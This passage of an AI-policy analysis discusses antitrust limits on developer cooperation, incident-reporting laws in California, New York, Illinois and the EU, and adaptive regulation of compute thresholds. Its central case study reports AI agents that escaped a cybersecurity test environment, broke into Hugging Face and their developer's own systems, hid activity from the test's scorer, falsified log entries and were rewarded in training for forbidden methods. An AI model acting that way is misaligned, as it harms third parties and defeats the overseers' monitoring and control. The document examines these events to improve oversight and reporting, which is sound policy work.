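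Joint delays are much more contentious than exchanging information. In mid-September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the rivals were cooperating on safety. Three days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow improvements to their products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements, which gives the companies' lawyers a reason to advise saying less. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported the administration's criticism of the companies' request for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal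 exemption for slowing AI, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

These objections are much weaker against sharing lessons. Explaining a jailbreak to a rival does not reduce what either company offers its customers, so Congress could protect that kind of exchange without allowing joint delays. Guidance would be faster than a statute, but as Just Security notes, it would not protect companies from private lawsuits like the one in September. Cybersecurity companies once had the same worry. The agencies issued a reassuring statement in April 2014, but Congress still found it necessary to pass a law 20 months later.

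Legal protection would make it easier for companies to talk to each other, but the public might learn no more than it does now. The bill would not require companies to publish any lessons, and it would keep their notices of planned delays secret.

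## Compulsory incident reporting and investigation

When a company shares lessons voluntarily, it chooses which failures to describe. Incident reporting laws limit that choice by requiring developers to tell an authority about certain incidents. California and the EU already have such laws, New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, and Britain has none.

Compulsory reporting faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but California officials said the event did not meet the reporting threshold in their law.

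### From an event to a safer industry

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that harmed someone and near misses as incidents. It found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Even a perfect definition would determine only which events a developer reports, and reporting is one of several steps.

| Step | What has to happen | One way it can fail |
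|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the event and sees that it is serious | Monitoring does not cover that use of the model |
| Records | The developer keeps the logs and the model itself | Routine deletion removes them, or the model has altered them |
| Report | The developer tells an authority | The event falls outside the legal definition |
| Investigation | Somebody works out how and why it happened | Investigators see only what the company selects |
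| Finding | They identify causes that someone could remove | They study the model and ignore the staff's decisions |
| Fix | The developer changes its models, safeguards or procedures | Nobody checks that it did |
| Circulation | Other developers learn the cause and the remedy | The report stays confidential |

If each of the seven steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 21% of events would make other companies safer. The 80% is hypothetical, but failures compound across the steps, so a reporting duty can achieve little by itself.

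### How aviation does it

In American aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and cabin crew report near misses and their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, has no power to punish them, and removes their names before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, and it involved no accident or crime, the Federal Aviation Administration (the regulator) generally waives the penalty.

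The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, investigates accidents. Airlines must notify it immediately and preserve the wreckage and recordings. The board determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone, and its reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it, but it may refuse them.

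*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI as "security-critical", like aviation, nuclear power and some life sciences research, and argues for an incident regime required by law. That seems fair given the possible damage, but AI lacks several things that make aviation's incident system work.

Anonymity would probably be harder to protect in frontier AI than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report hides who made the mistake. Only about a dozen companies build frontier models, and anyone who follows the industry could probably guess which one a report was about.

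Air crash investigators have wreckage, witnesses and a recorder built to survive the crash, whereas most of the evidence about an AI incident is on the developer's own servers, and the model under investigation may have tampered with it. Publishing a detailed account of how a model broke into a company could also help the next attacker, while publishing the cause of an engine failure rarely helps anyone bring down an aircraft.

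Findings may also go out of date faster than in aviation. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but an AI developer may replace its model before an investigation ends. Lessons about monitoring, or about who has the authority to stop a test, should last longer.

### What the laws require

The three state laws share a definition, as the texts from AGORA, the New York State Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly show. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

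- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

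Only the deception clause can apply when nobody is harmed. Heron's break-in to a practice network, for example, would probably not count, because its owner had set it up to be attacked and Heron deceived nobody.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds reporting deadlines, including one for serious cybersecurity breaches.

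| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe it | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
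| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Same | Same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Near misses | Only under the deception clause | Same | Same | No |
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain if the model is not on the market |
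| Official summary | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 | Yearly from January 2029 | None required of developers |

New York and Illinois chose a better starting point for the deadline than California did. A company could delay "discovering" an incident by prolonging its internal review, but it would have more trouble denying that it already had enough facts for a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

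The states require a report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Officials must review the reports, but the reporting sections do not require them to investigate. They may pass reports to other government bodies, and must publish anonymised totals once a year. The Frontier Model Forum says such channels are meant to get timely, actionable information to the right people, but another developer could not learn what to fix from a yearly total.

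Federal law could replace some of these requirements, because California's office can designate an equivalent federal rule that developers can follow instead. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes one possible source of such a rule, the FRONTIER Act, which six House members introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident.

### Who knew what, and when

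The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), news reports, and a timeline based on OpenAI's disclosures, published in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet when it should have no access |
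| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 to 7 | Another alert reveals a serious compromise of an internal service; OpenAI makes partial repairs and resumes the evaluations |
| July 10 to 13 | The models break into Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
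| July 19 | An internal alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own models to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| July 23 to 29 | OpenAI shuts down the research models, and finds the last active copy on July 29 |

Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

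OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly one day after making the connection, so it would have met any of the deadlines in the table of laws. No reporting deadline would have shortened the long delay before that, because the deadlines run only from when a company learns of an incident. OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these evaluations. It later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

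Communication within OpenAI also failed. The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. OpenAI concedes in its blog post that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report uses the milder "could have", as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

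### Reportable in Brussels but not in Sacramento

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's position that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. This is understandable given the law's wording. There is no sign that anyone died or was injured, or that the damage came close to $1 billion, which rules out every clause except the one on deception.

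The deception clause is a closer call. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some agents tried to conceal what they were doing, though mainly from the software that scored the test. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, so the exemption for tests that deliberately elicit deception does not seem to fit. The condition of materially increased catastrophic risk is harder to meet. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which supports reporting it, but the theft of limited private data falls far short of a disaster with more than 50 victims. California's reading is defensible, but a law that leaves room for doubt about an incident like this one has a serious gap.

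According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), the incident was reportable in the EU, but similar ones in future may not be. The Act's general definition is not an obvious fit because nobody was hurt, but the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

The Act may prove weak in future cases because its duties apply only to models that a provider has placed on the EU market. An internal-only research model was responsible for most of what happened in July, but METR attributes about 5% of the agents to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers. Had the research model acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it had nothing to report. The Commission also could not yet fine a company for failing to report, because its enforcement powers began on August 2.

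OpenAI responded by asking California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. OpenAI had originally opposed the law, and was the first major developer to request changes to it.

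The proposal defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Helpfully, "could" would include some near misses. But the definition covers only harm to others. From July 13 to 19 the models also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and under this wording the company would apparently not have to report that part. An amendment limited to third parties would close the gap exposed in July but leave out events inside a company that may give earlier warning.

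### What the August reports left open

On July 24, as other AI executives demanded details, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The 37-page report appeared on August 26, alongside a 91-page report by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report found that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, since models sometimes received rewards after using methods they were not supposed to use. OpenAI now has clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

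METR and Redwood investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The company gave them around 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the raw reasoning, and added more data when they pointed out gaps. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR said there were no important redactions beyond those marked in the text.

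Still, most of the records were missing some of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained entries that agents had falsified. As far as the investigators could see, the falsified entries were all small tests. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have detected it.

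The bigger limitation was the list of questions. According to Redwood Research's copy of the report, the parties agreed on seven, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the nature of the test contributed to the misbehaviour. They agreed to leave out how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, and whether OpenAI investigated and responded properly. The outsiders' scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

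Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, though METR's report outlines them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was impressed by the outside report but disappointed by OpenAI's, which he found short on self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. This is the most important omission, as neither report establishes who decided to resume the evaluations on July 7, what that person knew, or whether anyone objected.

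### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. Reporting laws contributed little to public knowledge of them. The July case illustrates each of the brief's seven recommendations.

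| GovAI's recommendation | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Include near misses | No American law required OpenAI to report the internal compromise it found on July 5 |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The models were under evaluation, and OpenAI never meant to release the main one |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | METR and Redwood came by invitation |
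| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | OpenAI learned that the agents were its own four days after Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Most of the agents' records were incomplete |
| Pilot a safe harbour for candid, early reports | OpenAI's disclosure was followed by several official inquiries |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI published its plans, but no state law makes anyone check them |

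Most of these measures should be fairly uncontroversial in principle. Keeping records for a fixed period mainly requires storage, and companies already sign much of their internet traffic in ways that could help identify an agent's owner. Rules on near misses, safe harbours and compulsory investigation involve harder choices.

### Near misses

If each escape from a test environment has a 2% chance of causing legally reportable harm, the chance that ten escapes in a row go unreported is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. An authority that hears only about harm will usually learn of the problem late, and for catastrophic risks it may not learn of it until the catastrophe happens.

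If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied to the internal compromise that OpenAI found on July 5, a report would have been due by July 8, two days before the models began breaking into Hugging Face. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due by July 20. An official probably could not have read and acted on a report in two days, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write it and might have asked what other teams had seen. Even under California's deadline, a report on the May 26 observation would have been due by June 10.

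The main objection to compulsory reporting is the number of reports it could generate. OpenAI's review found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment increased during one training run. A state office that received a notice for each attempt would be unable to spot the important ones. A workable rule might require an individual report only when a model bypasses a control meant to contain it and reaches a system it should not have reached. Developers could include totals for lesser events in the internal risk summaries they already send to the states every quarter.

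A company that looks harder for near misses finds more of them, so a duty to report them rewards poor monitoring unless the law also requires adequate monitoring. OpenAI has proposed such a requirement.

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends a compulsory system, with voluntary reporting for events outside its scope and a separate channel for the public. Aviation also gets many of its near-miss reports voluntarily. Thousands of pilots report, so the system still works when some don't. But if one of a dozen frontier developers doesn't report, the authority could lose its only evidence of a new danger. It therefore seems justified to require reports of the most serious near misses and leave the rest voluntary.

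### Safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from some of the legal consequences of what it reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that such protection could overcome developers' reluctance to disclose information that exposes them to lawsuits.

OpenAI's experience shows why a company might be reluctant to report an incident. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the same week the company published its report. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and attorneys general in several other states were also inquiring. OpenAI had little choice but to disclose, because Hugging Face had already gone public. But outsiders don't notice most near misses, and a company whose models escape unnoticed can see what happened to OpenAI and has a strong incentive to keep quiet.

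The objection to legal protection for companies that report incidents is that they could avoid paying for their own negligence by reporting it. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decisions and should not lose the right to compensation because OpenAI reported the incident. A narrow protection could stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but leave them free to prove the same facts from other records. American law treats the findings of crash investigators similarly. A broader protection that waived penalties for the incident would be much harder to defend, especially for a company that had ignored repeated warnings.

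IAPS also supports sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would stop a safe harbour from protecting misleading reports. New York already allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones, though only against large developers. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because nobody knows how much legal protection would increase candour. Legal protection would not have helped in May or June, when OpenAI's staff had seen the signs but not understood them.

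Aviation's confidential reporting system protects individuals, and the closest equivalent in AI might be a channel for employees. Through it, an engineer who saw an evaluation restart too soon could report it even if the company never did. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. SB 53 already provides for reports from certain employees, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists enhanced internal whistleblower duties among the distinctive features of the Illinois law.

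### Compulsory investigation

METR's investigation is the best evidence for and against making such investigations compulsory. OpenAI gave METR access while its own inquiry was still under way, shared more data than it first planned, and published nothing that contradicted METR. The investigation took four weeks, whereas a major air crash investigation often takes a year or more. OpenAI's researchers helped METR, but an official agency with subpoena power might have had to deal with the company's lawyers instead.

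But METR also acknowledged a conflict of interest. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and knew that a harsh report could discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not need to be invited. It could also choose its own questions, which matters more than the quantity of data. OpenAI shared extensive records of what the agents did, but the agreement did not cover its managers' decisions.

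The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and CSET recommends a permanent agency to conduct them. The agency could have trouble finding experts, since most people who understand frontier training work for the companies. The National Transportation Safety Board faces a similar difficulty and has the aircraft's manufacturer supply engineers, who work under the board's supervision. A small AI board could do the same with a developer's staff and hire groups such as METR for other expertise. It would still need its own computing budget so that it did not rely on credits from the company under investigation.

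Compulsory investigation also needs a high threshold. If every escape from a test environment triggered an investigation, companies would spend months answering questions about minor events, and the board would lack time for serious ones. A breach of another company's systems would be a reasonable starting point. Near misses could also qualify when a model had defeated several independent safeguards. Investigators could publish an early account within weeks and the full findings later. Details that would help attackers would go only to other developers and governments.

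### "Rogue" agents and managers' decisions

Nguyen and colleagues object to how companies and some officials describe the July incident. They argue that calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" treats the result of human decisions as the independent intent of a machine. They consider the incident a set of conventional safety failures, for which regulators can hold a company responsible, and warn that investigations that begin with the model's behaviour may support the company's defence.

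The timeline strongly supports them. Staff decided that the June alert did not require a shutdown, and the company resumed the evaluations after partial repairs in July. It had monitoring software but did not use it on those tests. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software of its ordinary products. Managers could have changed all of these things without understanding why the model behaved as it did.

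Nguyen and colleagues go too far if they mean that the model's behaviour is a distraction. Other developers need to know whether a common training method produces agents that ignore their limits, because better management at OpenAI would not remove that danger elsewhere. Crash investigators examine both the engine and the airline's decision to keep flying with a known fault. Similarly, AI incident investigators can describe an agent's behaviour as misaligned without suggesting that nobody was responsible for it.

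Prosecutors have to establish fault, while safety investigators need staff to speak openly about their mistakes. Separate institutions, as in aviation, would allow both, provided that the safety investigators can examine management as well as the model. In August, METR and Redwood could ask how agents reasoned about joining the attack, but not why OpenAI had restarted the evaluations on July 7.

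## What adaptive regulation requires

Even a complete account of the July incident would make other companies safer only if someone could change the rules in response. In California, only the legislature can extend SB 53 to cover a similar event. Adaptive regulation is designed from the start to change as evidence arrives, through a set procedure that doesn't require a new statute each time.

Adaptive regulation can be strict. American aviation officials can ground a type of aircraft within days under strict rules that are easy to revise. Light regulation isn't necessarily adaptive, since a weak rule can stay the same for decades. Adaptive regulation also differs from self-regulation, in which companies write the rules and can loosen them when they like, as developers can with their own safety frameworks under SB 53. Frequent legislation is closer to adaptive regulation because the rules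 do change, but every change needs a new majority, and nobody has to look at the evidence first.

### The problem of timing

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and actively looking for signs that they were wrong.

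In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen searched American environmental, health and safety regulation for what they called planned adaptation, in which regulators commit in advance to re-examine a rule and organise an effort to gather new evidence before they do. They found few examples. One of the clearest was the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from independent scientists. The agency has often missed this deadline, but outsiders can sue to make it act.

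### Six requirements

The regulator missed Heron's successor because the model's training compute fell below a threshold that nobody had revised. To revise it in time, the regulator would have needed several things in place.

The threshold would have needed a measurable aim. A regulator that wants to cover the 15 most capable models can count how many of them the threshold covers, and one that wants to catch every model able to break into a defended network can test models for that ability. But a threshold can't clearly fail at "keeping up with technology", so opposing sides can cite the same fact as a reason to raise or lower it.

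The regulator would also have needed regular evidence from notices, tests and incident reports, including evidence about models just outside the rule. If a regulator receives evidence only about models above the threshold, it can learn about dangerous models below the threshold only from what companies and campaigners choose to tell it.

Someone must then have the power to amend the rule, or the review can only produce a recommendation. The review also needs a mandatory trigger, because a busy agency can otherwise keep putting it off. The trigger could be a date or an event, such as a serious incident involving a model below the threshold.

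Able staff matter more in this field than in most because there are so few developers. Suppose two of the six developers using one safeguard have a serious incident, compared with five of the six using another. Even if the safeguards worked equally well, a difference at least this large in favour of the first would occur by chance about one time in eight. With only a dozen developers, a regulator can rarely rely on statistics and needs people who understand why each failure happened. Without them, it will either accept the companies' explanations or leave the rule unchanged.

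The last requirement is a limit on the regulator. Officials should give notice of a rule change, publish their reasons and allow an appeal. Otherwise they could use the power to revise rules quickly to reward or punish particular companies.

| Requirement | EU compute threshold | California's SB 53 | Federal testing framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable aim | To "reflect the state of the art" | Numbers for catastrophic harm, but no target for whom the law should cover | Skill at cyberattack, with no published pass mark |
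| Flow of evidence | Notices, model reports, incident reports, requests for information | Safety frameworks, quarterly risk summaries, incident reports | Access to models up to 30 days before release |
| Power to amend | The Commission | The legislature; officials only recommend | The executive branch |
| Forced review | None | Every year, starting by January 1, 2027 | None published |
| Able staff | About 40 in the AI safety unit, plus a scientific panel | Still building | Outsiders cannot tell |
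| Limits | Consultation, a veto for Parliament and Council, the courts | The ordinary legislative process | None published |

### The EU has the power but no deadline

According to the recital that explains the EU's threshold, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the figure should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and capability benchmarks should supplement it. Article 51 makes updating the threshold a duty of the Commission, which "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend it "when necessary", in the wording on the legal site ai-act-law.eu.

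A delegated act lets the Commission change non-essential parts of a law. The Commission consults experts, including those of the member states, and adopts the text. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to block it, or six if either asks for more time. If neither objects, the change becomes law.

There is no public sign that the Commission had used this power by early December 2026, three years after negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold, though it had discussed doing so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision together with a way for companies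 to rebut the presumption.

In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) called the threshold outdated in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Commission had still not committed to changing it, and tens of models were expected to pass it within months. The July amendments to the AI Act did not change the threshold.

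The Commission may be justified in waiting to update the threshold, because it can already exempt a model above it or designate one below it, and most of the extra models come from a few companies that it has to supervise anyway. But "when necessary" sets no deadline, so the Commission has never had to publish a justification for waiting.

It also lacks a clear aim to measure the threshold against. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service, that science alone could not settle which models the threshold should cover or when to update it. They advised using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing the threshold regularly. They added that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

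The evidence has improved. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel of independent experts helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment and what the companies changed afterwards. But the Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, and the published account of its November meeting lists work on cyber risk, weapons, manipulation and loss of control without mentioning the threshold. Much of the information also comes only from the companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about compute and test results.

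That would take more people. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI safety unit had about 40 in late September, according to *The New York Times*, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology that changes this fast.

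### California has the deadline but not the power

California's arrangement is almost the reverse. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, but it can only recommend changes. Legislators would have to pass a bill to move the 10²⁶ threshold, and the industry could fight it as it fought SB 1047.

SB 53's strength is the evidence it produces. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, traces the approach in its title to the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto. What companies disclose and public bodies verify under SB 53 should inform the next law, in California or elsewhere.

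Adaptive regulation could fail if officials accept vague frameworks, because they would have little to compare. Singer and colleagues warn that early choices, such as how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports, will shape the system for years. A law meant to produce evidence for later changes can therefore become hard to change itself. Adaptive regulation could also fail if the evidence leaves out important events, and the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside SB 53. The study lists better reporting of serious incidents, stronger capacity to evaluate models, and a response to AI that automates AI research among the things California still needs.

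Federal officials can move faster than either. They could presumably replace the tasks in their classified benchmark overnight, without a vote or a consultation. This is an advantage for a test of hacking skill, since the tasks go out of date as models improve. But outsiders can't tell whether officials changed the benchmark because models had improved, because a company complained or because the old version gave an unwelcome result, so they can't judge whether the framework adapts well.

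### Three ways to revise a compute threshold

Developers as well as regulators have asked for thresholds that change over time. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a 2024 policy paper from the AI company, suggested "dynamic rather than static thresholds", partly because companies might game a fixed figure. The method used to update a threshold determines how often someone has to exercise judgement, and about what.

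The simplest method is to set a fixed compute threshold and review it on a schedule. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, and the largest runs grow fivefold a year, as assumed earlier. The threshold is a fiftieth of the largest run after one year and a 250th after two. Annual reviews keep this drift tolerable, but missing one multiplies it by five. The EU's threshold is about half of GPT-4's training compute and about a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

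A scheduled review can add new regulatory tiers as well as adjust existing thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes adding a third tier to the AI Act, with a higher compute threshold above which the law would presume *severe* systemic risk. The EU could then reserve its heaviest duties for the largest models while keeping the current duties for the others.

An index removes the need for a decision each time. Every January, for example, the regulator could set the threshold at

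*T* = 0.1 × *M*

where *M* is the largest training run of the previous year. Because the rule uses last year's figure, *T* will be about a tenth of the largest run in January and a fiftieth by December.

The regulator could calculate *M* from confidential notices, so developers would not need to know how much compute their competitors had used. But anyone could multiply the published threshold by ten and learn the leader's training compute. The regulator could avoid this by rounding the threshold heavily, or by using the median of the five largest runs, which would also stop one developer's enormous run from exempting all the others.

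A threshold indexed to the largest training run would suit the aim that Erben and colleagues recommend. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year, which is within Erben and colleagues' range of 10 to 20. But the threshold would rise every year while models that pose the same dangers as earlier ones became cheaper to build, so those models would need a separate rule.

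The third method uses tested capability instead of compute. A proposal in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would combine several benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, into one score. It would set the weights using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results that best separates existing models. The enforcement authority would then pick a reference model, and models that score above it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

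In a simplified version with invented weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, a reference model that scored 70, 60, 80 and 90 on four tests would get 72.5. A new model that scored 80, 45, 85 and 95 would get 73 and cross the threshold, despite its much lower score on the second test. If that test covered biology, the rule would catch a model that is worse at biology than the reference model, because a high average doesn't show that a model has any particular dangerous skill.

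With this method, the regulator has to revise different things, but no less often. Popular benchmarks become too easy, and the best models then all score near 100%. New models can also shift the calculated weights, which could change the legal status of an older model that nobody had modified. The regulator would therefore have to freeze the weights between reviews. Choosing the reference model is still a decision about policy and risk, as the proposal acknowledges.

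Regulators can use measures of compute and capability together. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk fields. A regulator could use compute to get early notice, cheap benchmarks to decide which models need closer study, and thorough tests to decide what safeguards those models need. The compute threshold could then be fairly low and rarely change, because crossing it would place little burden on a developer.

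Any review also has to cover how developers count operations. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, an experimental type of model that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Based on energy use, they calculate that the 6 in the usual formula for training compute could fall to as little as 0.16, so a run that counts as 10²⁵ operations today would count as fewer than 3 × 10²³. A plain count of operations would probably fall much less. If such models became common, the Commission would have to choose between these two ways of counting, and that choice could matter more than the threshold itself.

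### Sandboxes, expiry dates and regulatory markets

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a company tests a new system under the regulator's supervision, according to an agreed plan. It is different from the closed computing environments, also called sandboxes, that models have escaped from. In the EU, a company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the AI Act. The company learns what the law requires of its product, and officials learn how the product behaves before they settle on detailed rules.

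The deadline for every EU country to have a regulatory sandbox running has moved from August 2026 to August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The amended Act also lets the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for certain AI systems, with priority for smaller companies.

Sandboxes suit products such as hiring software, where failures are frequent enough to observe and officials can stop the trial. Regulators would learn less from them about frontier models. The companies that most need watching may not volunteer, the EU's version gives priority to firms that do not build such models, and a few months of supervised use would seldom reveal a rare catastrophic failure. For frontier models, evaluators who work inside a developer are a closer equivalent to what sandboxes provide for other products.

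An expiry date forces a review by ending the rule unless somebody renews it, but this means that opponents of the rule only have to wait. The American law on sharing cybersecurity information, which Congress passed in December 2015 to ease companies' antitrust worries, lapsed at the end of September 2025 during a budget dispute, although nobody had concluded from the evidence that it was a mistake. Congress revived it about six weeks later.

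A legislature could reverse the default by providing, for example, that a compute threshold halves every year unless the regulator publishes a reasoned decision to set another figure. Developers would then want the review as much as anyone else. This could work for a threshold that triggers only a simple duty to notify. It would be a poor design for one that triggers expensive duties, because the threshold would soon cover university laboratories if the regulator failed to review it.

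*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a more radical approach. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

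This would solve some of the staffing problem, since private firms can pay AI experts what they earn elsewhere. A private regulator could also rewrite a test in a week. But the approach works only if its aim can be measured. With self-driving cars, a government can count accidents and compare the firms that oversee the cars. When the aim is to prevent catastrophes that have not yet happened, a lenient regulator would look as good as a strict one until the first disaster.

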